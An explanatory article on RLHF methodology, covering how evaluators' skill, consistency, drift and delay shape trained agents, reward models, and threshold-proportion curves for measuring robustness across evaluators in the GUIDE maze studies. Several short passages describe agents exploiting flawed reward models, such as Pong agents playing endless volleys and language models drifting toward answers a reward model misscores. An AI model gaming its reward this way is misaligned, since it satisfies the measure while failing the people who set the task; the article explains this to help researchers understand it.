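# How evaluator quality affects reinforcement learning from human feedback

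## How agents learn from human feedback, and how evaluators differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains artificial agents using people's judgements of what they do, so that the agents learn to do more of what people rate highly. Researchers use it for tasks whose goal people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as moving a robot gracefully or answering a question helpfully. The people who judge are the evaluators (also called trainers, teachers, annotators or labellers). They judge differently, and the same training method can produce a good agent with one evaluator and a poor one with another.

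### An agent in a maze

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on Find Treasure, a game that contains all the basic parts of reinforcement learning. The agent has to cross a maze that it can see only in part. Its state at each step is a picture from above of the area it has explored so far, and its action is to choose a point to move to. The policy, which turns states into actions, is a neural network whose weights change during training. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, with −1 for every step and +10 for reaching the treasure.

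The return is the sum of these rewards over one attempt, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. An agent that reaches the treasure on its sixth step collects −6 + 10 = 4. One that gets there on its twentieth collects −10. Most algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}.$$

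With the $\gamma$ of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues used, the six-step run is worth about 3.66.

This reward gives the agent almost no information until it has stumbled on the treasure at least once. A step earns a reward of −1 whether it leads into a dead end or in the right direction. A person watching the screen can immediately tell the two apart, or can at least tell whether the agent is searching or going in circles.

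### Ratings and comparisons

Evaluators can give scalar feedback, rating behaviour with a number as it happens. TAMER, a method from 2009, fits a function to the evaluator's ratings, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) added a deep neural network so that the method could work from images. With 15 minutes of feedback, it trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling better than its human trainers. COACH, from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), treats a rating as a measure of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. In GUIDE, the evaluator moves a mouse over a continuous scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), and the system adds each rating to the game's own reward.

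From such ratings one can train a reward model, which predicts what the evaluator would have said about behaviour that the evaluator never rated. With scalar feedback this is ordinary regression. If $f_i$ is the rating for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $\hat H$ is the model, training minimises

$$L = \sum_i \left[\hat H(s_i, a_i) - f_i\right]^2.$$

A move that the evaluator rated 0.6 and the model puts at 0.1 adds 0.25 to the loss.

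The other form of feedback is a comparison. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. The answer becomes a preference label $y$: 1 if the evaluator prefers clip A, 0 if clip B, and 0.5 for no preference. (If the evaluator found the clips impossible to compare, the researchers threw the pair out.) To fit a reward model to labels of this kind one needs a rule that connects rewards with choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

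$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Here $r(A)$ is the reward that the model predicts for the whole of clip A. Suppose that in clip A the agent turns into an unexplored corridor and the model gives it 1.2, while in clip B it circles near the start and gets 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. A difference of 3 would make it 0.95, and a difference of zero 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons therefore cannot determine the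 absolute level of a reward.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between predictions and labels,

$$L = -\sum_i \left[y_i \log P(A_i \succ B_i) + (1 - y_i)\log P(B_i \succ A_i)\right].$$

In the example, a label for A gives a loss of 0.31 and a label for B gives a loss of 1.31. The label that contradicts the model's prediction changes its weights more, whether the evaluator had a good reason for it or pressed the wrong key. A label of 0.5 gives the lowest loss when the two rewards are equal, so training on it moves them closer together. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, so the predicted probability never rises above 0.95, however far apart the clips' rewards are.

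They chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Whether comparisons also make better training data is less clear. In simulated robot tasks, reward models that predicted comparisons did much better than models that predicted scores, but on Atari games neither did consistently better. Both kinds of data came from a program with access to the true reward, so the test compared how well reward models could be fitted to each kind and did not measure the effect of human inconsistency. Ratings can be converted into comparisons, though not the reverse, because two ratings always imply a comparison. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) bases its method on this conversion.

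### After the evaluator has left

People tire long before agents finish learning, so GUIDE splits training into a human phase, in which a person gives live feedback, and an automated phase, in which a reward model trained on that feedback replaces the person. In Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments, each phase lasted ten minutes. Ji and Chen kept the ten minutes of human feedback but extended the automated phase to fifty, so the agent learned from predicted ratings for five-sixths of the training time.

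In this design, a bad reward model does little harm during the human phase, because the agent gets its ratings from the person while the model trains in the background. After the handover, the model supplies the ratings and no person corrects its errors. As the agent improves, it also reaches parts of the maze and ways of moving that never came up while the person was watching, so the model has to extrapolate. Optimisation makes this worse because the policy shifts towards whatever the model rates highly, including behaviour it rates highly by mistake.

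Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. A program with access to the true score made the comparisons, so mislabelling cannot explain the failure. The comparisons did not cover the agent's later behaviour, and an evaluator's own errors add to that problem.

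The standard pipeline for language models has the same weak point. Developers collect comparisons of answers, fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. Liu and colleagues explain that developers usually add a penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point, because otherwise it may drift towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

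### Ways in which evaluators differ

An evaluator's skill is how well their judgements track the agent's success at the task. In the maze, a skilled evaluator marks down an agent that moves quickly through corridors it has already searched, while a less skilled one approves because the agent is moving. Zhang and colleagues gave their 50 participants cognitive tests to see whether such differences have measurable causes.

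Consistency is different from accuracy, because an evaluator can be right on average but erratic from one moment to the next, or reliably wrong. The best data on consistency come from ratings of text. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, 16.7% of the ratings of requests with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points.

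Drift is a gradual change in an evaluator's standard during training. Unlike random inconsistency, it has a direction. Ji and Chen describe a typical pattern in which people first reward an agent for exploring, then rate the same behavior lower because they now expect the agent to head for the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it. But drift may not always be an error. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's ratings depend on how the agent has behaved so far, and COACH makes use of this dependence. The same dependence makes the data contradictory for a regression model that expects one fixed rating per action.

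Reaction delay matters only for live ratings, where the system has to work out which action each rating refers to. People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are rating, according to a figure cited by MacGlashan and colleagues. Deep TAMER applies each rating to whatever the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. GUIDE shifts all ratings back by a constant, 2 seconds for Bowling and 1 second for the maze games, which the researchers chose after trying the tasks themselves. Ji and Chen's data contain one rating every half second, so a participant half a second slower than the researchers had each rating credited one place too late. Such a participant may have excellent judgement, since the error comes from a mismatch between their reaction time and the software's constant.

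Evaluators also vary in attention, and their lapses can be hard to see because silence has no fixed meaning. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) report in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that some trainers mostly reward good actions and ignore bad ones, some mostly punish, and some hardly respond at all. Silence suggests disapproval when it comes from a trainer who usually rewards, but approval when it comes from one who usually punishes. Experimenters have also changed what silence means by changing the instructions.

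Finally, evaluators may want different things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on language research in which annotators can disagree because the material is ambiguous or their values differ, without anyone making a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three could pass any test of consistency and still disagree. Repeated questions do, however, reveal judgements with no preference behind them. When the researchers sorted 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange, they attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task, and 1 to a genuine view that had not yet settled. The sorting relied on judgement and the sample is small, but it suggests that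 a good deal of inconsistency arises because there is no right answer, rather than because evaluators are careless.

The maze is simpler in this respect because the agent either finds the treasure in time or does not. An evaluator who prefers a thorough search to a quick one will therefore look the same in the results as a less skilled evaluator.

The quality of a person's feedback also depends on the circumstances. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software for studying human feedback, lists six influences. Experiments can isolate the three that belong to the set-up: the type of feedback (comparisons may be more accurate than ratings), the task, and the stage of training. The other three are the evaluator's personality and knowledge, and the mental effort the job demands. Experiments can only partly measure these, because they are hard to separate from everything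 else. On this account, the same person may rate Bowling well but the maze badly, or compare clips well but score them badly.

### One agent for each evaluator, or one model for all

Researchers can see the effect of these differences clearly only if they keep each evaluator's feedback separate. In GUIDE, each participant trains their own agent on the same games with the same algorithm, so researchers can link each agent's score to one person's feedback and compare evaluators. The comparison is imperfect because training involves chance and each person gave only one session of feedback per game.

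Language-model developers normally pool evaluators' labels and fit a single reward model to them, although PRISM alone has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Liu and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry formula has only one reward function $r$, as if all annotators shared the same preferences and were equally reliable. Suppose that seven of ten evaluators prefer answer A and three prefer B. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), standard reward modelling reduces this split to a majority label for A, which discards the disagreement. Training on a label of 0.7 keeps the proportion and gives a best-fitting reward gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. But the gap would be the same if all ten evaluators were unsure and each picked A seven times out of ten, so it doesn't show whether evaluators have firmly different goals or are all uncertain.

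Pooling feedback also makes it hard to tell what went wrong. Christiano and colleagues had several contractors label a single training run. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of error-free synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often no better than 40% fewer synthetic labels. They suggest that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and the uneven pace of labeling may explain the gap. Because one agent learned from the whole group, they could not separate these possible causes.

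The choice of annotators can affect the labels considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from the harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. They did not train reward models on the filtered labels, and they leave open whether those models would have been better.

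## Measuring robustness: the share of evaluators whose agents reach a threshold

When each evaluator trains a separate agent, a study with 50 evaluators produces 50 scores for each method. The average score can be the same whether all the agents are mediocre or half are excellent and half are useless. Zhang and colleagues, and later Ji and Chen, therefore also plotted the share of evaluators whose agents reach a given score. They call a method more robust when more evaluators can train a good agent with it.

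### The threshold-proportion curve

Let $s_i(t)$ be the score of evaluator $i$'s agent after training time $t$, and let $N$ be the number of evaluators. For a threshold $x$, the curve is

$$S_t(x) = \frac{\text{number of evaluators with } s_i(t) \ge x}{N}.$$

The threshold $x$ runs along the horizontal axis and the share along the vertical. The curve starts at 1, because every agent reaches a low enough threshold, and falls by $1/N$ each time $x$ passes an agent's score. A steep drop means many agents have similar scores, and a long flat stretch means no agent scored in that range.

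In an invented example, ten evaluators each train one agent with method A and one with method B. Each agent's score is the percentage of test mazes in which it finds the treasure.

- Method A: 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90, 90
- Method B: 55, 58, 60, 60, 62, 63, 64, 65, 66, 67

Both lists run from lowest to highest, so scores in the same position need not belong to the same evaluator. Both means are 62.

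| Threshold | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| 50 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| 60 | 6/10 | 8/10 |
| 63 | 5/10 | 5/10 |
| 65 | 5/10 | 3/10 |
| 80 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| 90 | 3/10 | 0/10 |

Which method is more robust depends on the threshold. Method B is more robust at 50 and method A at 80, and the curves cross around 63. Researchers should choose the threshold based on the task. For example, if an agent that scores below 80 is useless, four evaluators have trained a usable agent with A and none have with B. Researchers should also choose the threshold before seeing the curves, because afterwards they could pick one that favors either method.

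### Performance profiles

The idea is older than its use with human feedback. Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, wanted to compare programs that solve mathematical optimisation problems. Average running times depend mostly on a few very hard problems. They also force the researcher to drop any problem that some program failed to solve, which is unfair to the programs that did solve it. Dolan and Moré instead divided each program's time on a problem by the fastest program's time, and plotted

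$$\rho_s(\tau) = \text{share of problems that program } s \text{ solves within } \tau \text{ times the best time}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the share of problems on which the program is fastest, and for very large $\tau$ it is the share the program solves at all. In their tests on optimal control and parameter estimation problems, the program LOQO was fastest on about 61%. MINOS was the most efficient choice for a user who needed to solve only 75% of the problems, and SNOPT could solve over 90% given enough time. Each of the three had the highest curve over some range of $\tau$, just as A and B each lead over some range of thresholds.

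The threshold-proportion curve replaces the problems in a performance profile with evaluators and the times with scores. The curve falls from left to right, while a performance profile rises, because high scores are good and long times are bad. Dolan and Moré show that changing the result on one of $n$ problems moves the profile by at most $1/n$ at any point. Likewise, one of $N$ evaluators can move the threshold-proportion curve by at most $1/N$, or 2 percentage points in a group of 50. If the score of method B's weakest agent fell from 55 to 5, the mean would fall by 5 points, the share at threshold 50 would go from 10/10 to 9/10, and the share at 60 would stay at 8/10.

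Unlike the threshold-proportion curve, a performance profile depends on which programs are in the comparison, since adding a faster one changes every program's ratio to the best time. The threshold-proportion curve uses absolute scores, so adding a third method doesn't change the curves for A and B. However, absolute scores can't be pooled across tasks with different scales, so both GUIDE papers have a separate row of plots for each game.

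Agarwal and colleagues brought these profiles to reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They put the tasks on a common scale and plot the share of training runs that score above $\tau$. For a single task, with evaluators in place of runs, their curve is $S_t(x)$, except in how it treats scores exactly at the threshold. If one method's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first method stochastically dominates the second, and its mean, median and minimum are at least as high. Agarwal and colleagues note that curves often cross, in which case neither method dominates.

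### Mean, median and worst case

For scores that cannot be negative, the area under the curve is the mean:

$$\int_0^\infty S_t(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(t).$$

This is because each evaluator can be drawn as a horizontal strip of height $1/N$ that runs from zero to their agent's score. Stacked with the longest at the bottom, the strips exactly fill the region under the curve. The regions for A and B have the same area, but B's is close to a rectangle while A's slopes down to the right. The identity holds for success rates and Bowling scores. The raw return in the maze games can go below zero, so there the identity holds only if one also subtracts the area between the curve and 1 to the left of zero.

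The median is where the curve crosses one half. A's curve is flat at one half between 60 and 70, so its median is by convention the midpoint, 65, while B's is 62.5. The minimum, or worst case, is the highest threshold that every evaluator's agent reaches, which is 20 for A and 55 for B. The methods therefore tie on the mean, but A is slightly ahead on the median and B is far ahead on the minimum.

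The minimum depends on a single evaluator. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses a steadier measure from finance, the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of the results. For the worst 30%, it is 30 with method A and about 57.7 with method B. When Chan and colleagues ranked standard algorithms on simulated control tasks and Atari games, those with the best median were not always the most reliable. A related measure from Agarwal and colleagues, the optimality gap, is the average shortfall below a target. With a target of 60, the gap is 10 points for A and 0.7 for B. With a target of 90, it is 28 for both, because no result exceeds 90 and the gap is then 90 minus the mean.

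Some summary statistics exclude the failures that a measure of robustness should count. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, and Agarwal and colleagues proposed it to get stable comparisons from few runs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) object in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that with some algorithms the discarded runs are real failures, such as agents that learned to jump off a cliff in every episode. With 50 evaluators, the interquartile mean would exclude about a dozen evaluators with the worst agents.

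### Panels at successive times

Each curve shows results at one point in training. The GUIDE papers place several panels side by side, each for a later training time than the last, and the curve moves up and to the right as agents improve.

Suppose the scores above come from minute 20, and that by minute 60 the agents have changed as follows (again invented):

- Method A: 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 90, 95, 95, 95, 95
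- Method B: 60, 63, 65, 65, 67, 68, 69, 70, 71, 72

After forty more minutes of training, both means have risen from 62 to 67, so a plot of average scores over time would show the two methods improving equally. With B, the score at every position in the list rose by 5, while with A the lower half of the list did not change. In the panels, A's two curves coincide up to a threshold of 70 and separate only beyond it. The share reaching 50 stays at 7/10, while the share reaching 90 grows from 3/10 to 5/10. A's median still rises from 65 to 75, because one of the two middle agents improved.

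The timing of a panel affects what it measures. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides training runs into an unstable initial stage, a learning stage and a convergence stage. A panel from the learning stage largely reflects how fast agents learn. Chan and colleagues note that scores during training often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level, and a curve drawn then drops, runs flat and drops again. Only a later panel can show whether the agents in the lower cluster were learning slowly or had stopped improving.

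The share of evaluators whose agents reach a threshold doesn't show how individual agents change. If one evaluator's agent fell from 90 to 40 while another's rose from 40 to 90, the share would be the same at every threshold before and after. Detecting such a collapse requires each agent's own history, for instance its drawdown, which Chan and colleagues define as the drop from its highest score so far.

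"Reaching a threshold at time $t$" can also mean either scoring at least $x$ at that moment, as in the formula above, or having done so at some point up to then. Under the second definition, the curve can never fall, even if agents forget what they learned, and lucky test results count permanently. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which searches for new learning algorithms automatically, illustrates the bias from lucky results. Its winning programs had the highest scores among many candidates, and on 7 of 9 tasks they scored slightly lower in a fresh test.

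One can also fix the threshold and plot the share against time. At a threshold of 60, method B goes from 8/10 to 10/10, while method A stays at 6/10. Optimisation researchers use both kinds of plot. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) describes accuracy profiles, which compare programs given the same fixed budget. The GUIDE panels correspond to these accuracy profiles.

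### How much 50 evaluators can establish

By Zhang and colleagues' account, most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten participants. Fifty is a large group by that standard, but a share estimated from 50 people is still rough. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. If a share $\hat p$ of $N$ evaluators reach the threshold, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}},$$

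with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. When 30 of 50 evaluators succeed, the share is 60% and the interval runs from about 46% to 72%. When 9 of 15 succeed, which is the size of the high-scoring subgroup in both GUIDE papers, it runs from about 36% to 80%. A gap of 10 points between two curves is well within the noise for either group.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, fails when the observed success rate is close to 100%, which is where robustness claims are strongest. With 10 successes out of 10, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that every evaluator would succeed. The Wilson interval is 72% to 100%. For Method A's 7/10 at the same threshold, the Wilson interval is about 40% to 89%, so even the large difference at threshold 50 could be due to chance in which ten people took part.

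An interval for a share is sound whatever the distribution of scores, because each evaluator either reaches the threshold or doesn't. Intervals for a mean are less reliable. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which about 5% of runs of the algorithm DQN fail badly. A sample of ten runs includes none of these failures about 60% of the time, and the resulting interval is then too narrow and too high. About 30 runs were enough to estimate that mean accurately. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) found that the usual resampling intervals failed so often with few runs that it recommends at least 100 runs for each combination of algorithm and task.

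A Wilson interval applies to one threshold chosen in advance. A band that contains the entire true curve with 95% confidence has to be wider. Under the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, it extends $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2N)}$ on each side of the estimated curve, which is 19 percentage points with 50 evaluators and 35 with 15. The wider band is appropriate when a researcher scans two curves for their widest gap.

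Claims about the floor need a different calculation, because the lowest score tends to fall as more evaluators are sampled, even if they are equally good. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which give a range that will contain at least a given share of future agents' scores, with a given confidence. In the simplest one-sided version, if $N$ agents all scored at least $m$, then with 95% confidence at least a share $0.05^{1/N}$ of all such agents would do so. That share is 94% for 50 evaluators, 82% for 15 and 74% for ten. Method B's floor of 55 therefore gives little assurance that the next evaluator's agent will score at least 55.

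All of this assumes the agents' scores are independent. They are not independent if a method trains every agent on one shared reward model, because an error in that model would lower all the scores together.

### Separating evaluators from luck

Agents differ even without evaluators, so a wide curve is not enough to show that evaluators differ. Each training run starts with random weights in the neural network, and random events and choices then determine what the agent experiences. In a simulation, all of this is fixed by the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Most ended with a return of about −450 and some with about −250, so the mean of −425 described almost none of them. In *RLDISCOVER*, runs of one program on a version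 of the same task either solved it, with a score of about −130, or failed at exactly −200. The mean was −178.6 with three seeds and −144.9 with ten. Eight of the ten runs reached the goal, which gives one point on a threshold-proportion curve for seeds.

A few runs can agree by chance, making a result look more certain than it is. In the tests of *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the first three runs on each of two tasks agreed and gave a narrow interval, which the next 17 runs contradicted.

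If each evaluator trains one agent once, their skill and their luck arrive in a single number. A simple model of the score of evaluator $i$ in session $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \mu + e_i + u_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $e_i$ is the lasting effect of having this evaluator, and $u_{ij}$ is everything that varies between sessions, including the seed and the person's attention that day. If the two effects are independent, their variances add up: $\sigma^2 = \sigma_e^2 + \sigma_u^2$. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 20, and so a variance of 400. If $u_{ij}$ has a standard deviation of 16, it accounts for 256 of that variance, and evaluators account for the other 144, or 36%. With only one session per person, we can't distinguish this case from one in which evaluators account for all of the variance or none of it. The split also limits how well a test of evaluators could predict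 scores, since even a perfect measure of $e_i$ would correlate with single-session scores at only $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$.

Testing adds further noise. Zhang and colleagues tested each saved Bowling agent on one game of ten rolls, and each maze agent on 100 episodes. If every maze agent had a true success rate of 60%, about 18% of them would succeed in 65 or more of their 100 episodes. This noise widens the curve. Running more test episodes would reduce it and require no human time.

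The most direct control for luck is to train about 50 agents that receive no human feedback and differ only in their seeds, then draw the same curve for them. If their curve is as wide as the evaluators' curve, luck could account for all the differences between evaluators. Zhang and colleagues ran DDPG, the learning algorithm GUIDE builds on, with five seeds when they analysed how agents explore, but a curve from five agents moves in steps of 20 percentage points. The control is also imperfect because feedback may change how much luck matters. An agent that depends on finding the treasure by chance may vary more than one that a person steers towards unexplored corridors. Agents trained by a simulated teacher that applies the same feedback rule in every run would be a closer comparison.

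If each evaluator trains several agents, researchers can estimate $\sigma_u$ from the differences between the same person's agents. Averaging each person's scores also reduces the effect of luck. In the example, averaging over four sessions cuts the variance due to luck from 256 to 64, and evaluators then account for 69% of the variance in people's average scores. Four sessions on one of GUIDE's maze games would take each person 40 minutes of live rating. Practice and fatigue would also affect the scores, so the order of games and methods has to vary between people.

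Repeating only the automated phase takes less work but gives less information. Ji and Chen averaged their results over five seeds and started the later training from checkpoints saved at the end of the human phase. This reduces the effect of chance in the later training, but not in each person's ten minutes with the agent. Averaging can also hide failures. If an evaluator's five agents score 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100, their average of 60 passes a threshold of 50, although two of the agents are useless.

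**Pairing.** When the question is which of two methods is better, both should use the same evaluators, and the analysis should use each person's difference between the methods. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out the gain for experiments that share random seeds, and the same algebra applies to shared evaluators. With $n$ pairs, the variance of the estimated difference is

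$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{independent}} - \frac{2}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0),$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the scores under the two methods. With 50 evaluators, standard deviations of 20 and a correlation of 0.36, the standard error falls from 4 points to 3.2. Stronger correlations help more. In Sharma's simulated economy, a comparison of tax policies with and without a universal basic income over 22 shared seeds put the effect on wealth inequality at −0.039. The paired 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which does not even settle the direction. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimate worse. This could happen with evaluators if one method suited strict raters and the other generous ones.

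Methods that differ only after the human phase allow especially close pairing, because they can start from the same recorded feedback. The threshold-proportion curve doesn't show this pairing, since it plots each method's scores without linking them by person. A paired comparison of shares uses only the evaluators who pass with one method and fail with the other. At threshold 50, three of the ten evaluators pass with B and fail with A, and none does the reverse. If the methods were equally good, all three would pass with the same method a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of a difference. With six such evaluators, all six would pass with the same method only about 3% of the time.

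### A high floor and low sensitivity

"Robust to evaluators" can mean that even the worst evaluator gets a decent agent, or that the choice of evaluator makes little difference. Chan and colleagues separate these as risk, which concerns the lower tail of a distribution, and dispersion, which concerns its width. They measure dispersion by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Studies still report both. For example, *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the interquartile range across training runs and the conditional value at risk.

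Method B has both a high floor and low sensitivity to the evaluator, so the two properties are easy to confuse. A method C with which every evaluator's agent scores 30 would have no sensitivity to the evaluator, but nobody would want it. Suppose a method D has scores of 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 100. With the medians of the lower and upper halves as quartiles, its interquartile range is 25 points, compared with 5 for B. The choice of evaluator matters much more with D, yet its curve is never below B's, and its worst agent scores higher than B's worst. D is the better choice for a developer who can recruit only one evaluator. Sensitivity matters more to someone who needs predictable results or wants to know whether careful recruitment is worthwhile.

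Low sensitivity may also mean that the feedback has little effect. GUIDE adds people's ratings to the game's own reward, so an agent can learn something even if its evaluator moves the mouse at random. A comparison with agents trained without feedback can show whether feedback helped. Suppose the median agent without feedback scores 45. None of method B's agents score below that, but three of method A's do, which suggests that feedback from some evaluators may have harmed A's agents. Half of the agents trained without feedback score above 45 too, so if 50% of evaluators have agents that do so, their feedback may have contributed nothing.

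Finally, the scoring rule can create or hide a floor in the scores. Patterson and colleagues show that ending Mountain Car episodes after 200 steps instead of 10,000 makes an algorithm look better and much less variable, because the worst attempts can no longer run for thousands of steps. The maze episodes in GUIDE end after 15 seconds, so an agent that would have found the treasure a second later counts as a failure, just like an agent stuck in a corner. As a result, two evaluators of very different skill can get the same score.

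## What fifty untrained evaluators achieved, and whether tests can pick the good ones

The 50 adults who trained agents in GUIDE had no experience with the algorithms or the games. Zhang and colleagues paid them $20 a session and asked them only to judge how well the agent was doing. In the two maze games, the participants' agents did much better on average than agents that learned from the game's reward alone. There is weaker evidence that developers could use cognitive tests to pick good evaluators in advance. Participants with high scores on a set of short tests tended to train better agents.

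### The games, the ratings and the baselines

Participants rated agents in three games. In Bowling, the agent chooses where to release the ball, how far it rolls before it curves, and which way it curves. It earns a point for every pin it knocks down. Find Treasure is the maze game described earlier. In 1v1 Hide-and-Seek, the agent chases a hider through a maze and earns +10 for catching it, the same reward as for finding the treasure. The hider follows a fixed program and runs away when the agent comes within a certain range.

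The system shifts each rating back by the fixed delay (two seconds in Bowling, one second in the mazes) and adds it to the game's reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + f_t.$$

An ordinary maze step earns −1 plus the evaluator's rating, so a rating of 0.6 brings it to −0.4 and a rating of −0.6 brings it to −1.6. Because ratings can't exceed 1, no step earns more than zero until the agent reaches its target, so an agent can't do well by wandering and collecting high ratings. In Bowling a single roll can earn ten points, so a rating between −1 and 1 probably matters less.

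Zhang and colleagues hold out one trajectory in five to check the reward model's predictions, and they stop training when the error on those trajectories no longer falls. The GUIDE paper reports ten minutes for each phase in all three games, but Ji and Chen, who later reused the recordings, report five minutes of Bowling feedback per person.

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with four baselines. Two standard algorithms, DDPG (which GUIDE builds on) and soft actor-critic (SAC), learned from the game's reward alone. In the mazes, a third set of agents received feedback from a formula written by experts, which rewarded exploring while the target was out of sight and getting closer once it was in view. This feedback has no noise or delay, so they treat its results as an upper bound for GUIDE.

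The fourth baseline, c-Deep TAMER, also learns from people. It extends Deep TAMER to continuous actions by training one neural network to predict how the evaluator would rate an action and a second to choose actions with high predicted ratings. It differs from GUIDE in several ways. Its evaluators choose from a few fixed responses instead of a continuous scale, and the agent does not use the game's own reward.

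The timing also differs. In the mazes, c-Deep TAMER applies each rating to actions between 0.2 and 1 second earlier, but the researchers estimate that the action a person is rating happened about one second earlier. Much of the credit may therefore have gone to actions that came after the one being rated, which would put c-Deep TAMER at a disadvantage in the games where GUIDE beat it most clearly.

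### Average results

In Bowling, all methods did about equally well, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG. In the mazes, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate for GUIDE up to 30 percent higher than DDPG's and 50 percent higher than c-Deep TAMER's. These figures seem to describe the 15 participants with the highest test scores, because the paper gives a separate result for all 50, who beat DDPG "by a large margin" and c-Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

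The direction of the result is clear, but the figures don't establish its typical size. "Up to" means that they come from the most favourable game and moment, and "30 percent higher" could mean a rise from 50% to 65% or from 50% to 80%.

GUIDE also reached the baselines' level in half the training time. Faster exploration seems to be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the maze the agents had seen at each step of an episode, and after only two minutes of feedback the GUIDE agents were uncovering it faster than the DDPG agents. DDPG later caught up, which fits the idea that people help most before the agent has found the treasure often enough to learn from the game's reward. But the analysis used only agents trained by the 15 top scorers, so it can't show whether the other 35 participants failed to encourage exploration or had some other problem.

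The two "up to" figures also imply that c-Deep TAMER, which had a person's help, at one point did worse than DDPG, which had none. When GUIDE led c-Deep TAMER by 50 percent, it led DDPG by at most 30 percent.

c-Deep TAMER did better in a companion study, *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), which describes the software platform behind GUIDE. The study tested it on the same three games, also with 50 participants, who may or may not be the same people. Among the 15 top scorers, c-Deep TAMER beat the algorithms without feedback by an average of 10 points in Bowling, learned faster than they did in Find Treasure, and matched them in Hide-and-Seek. So results for the same method on the same games can differ between studies, even within one laboratory.

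### How many evaluators reached each level

GUIDE's threshold-proportion curves compare the results the 50 evaluators achieved using GUIDE with those they achieved using c-Deep TAMER. Zhang and colleagues plotted the curves at 2, 6, 10 and 20 minutes. In the mazes, the first three panels cover the human phase and the last shows the end of the automated phase. If Bowling participants gave only five minutes of feedback, the automated phase in Bowling had already begun by the 6-minute panel.

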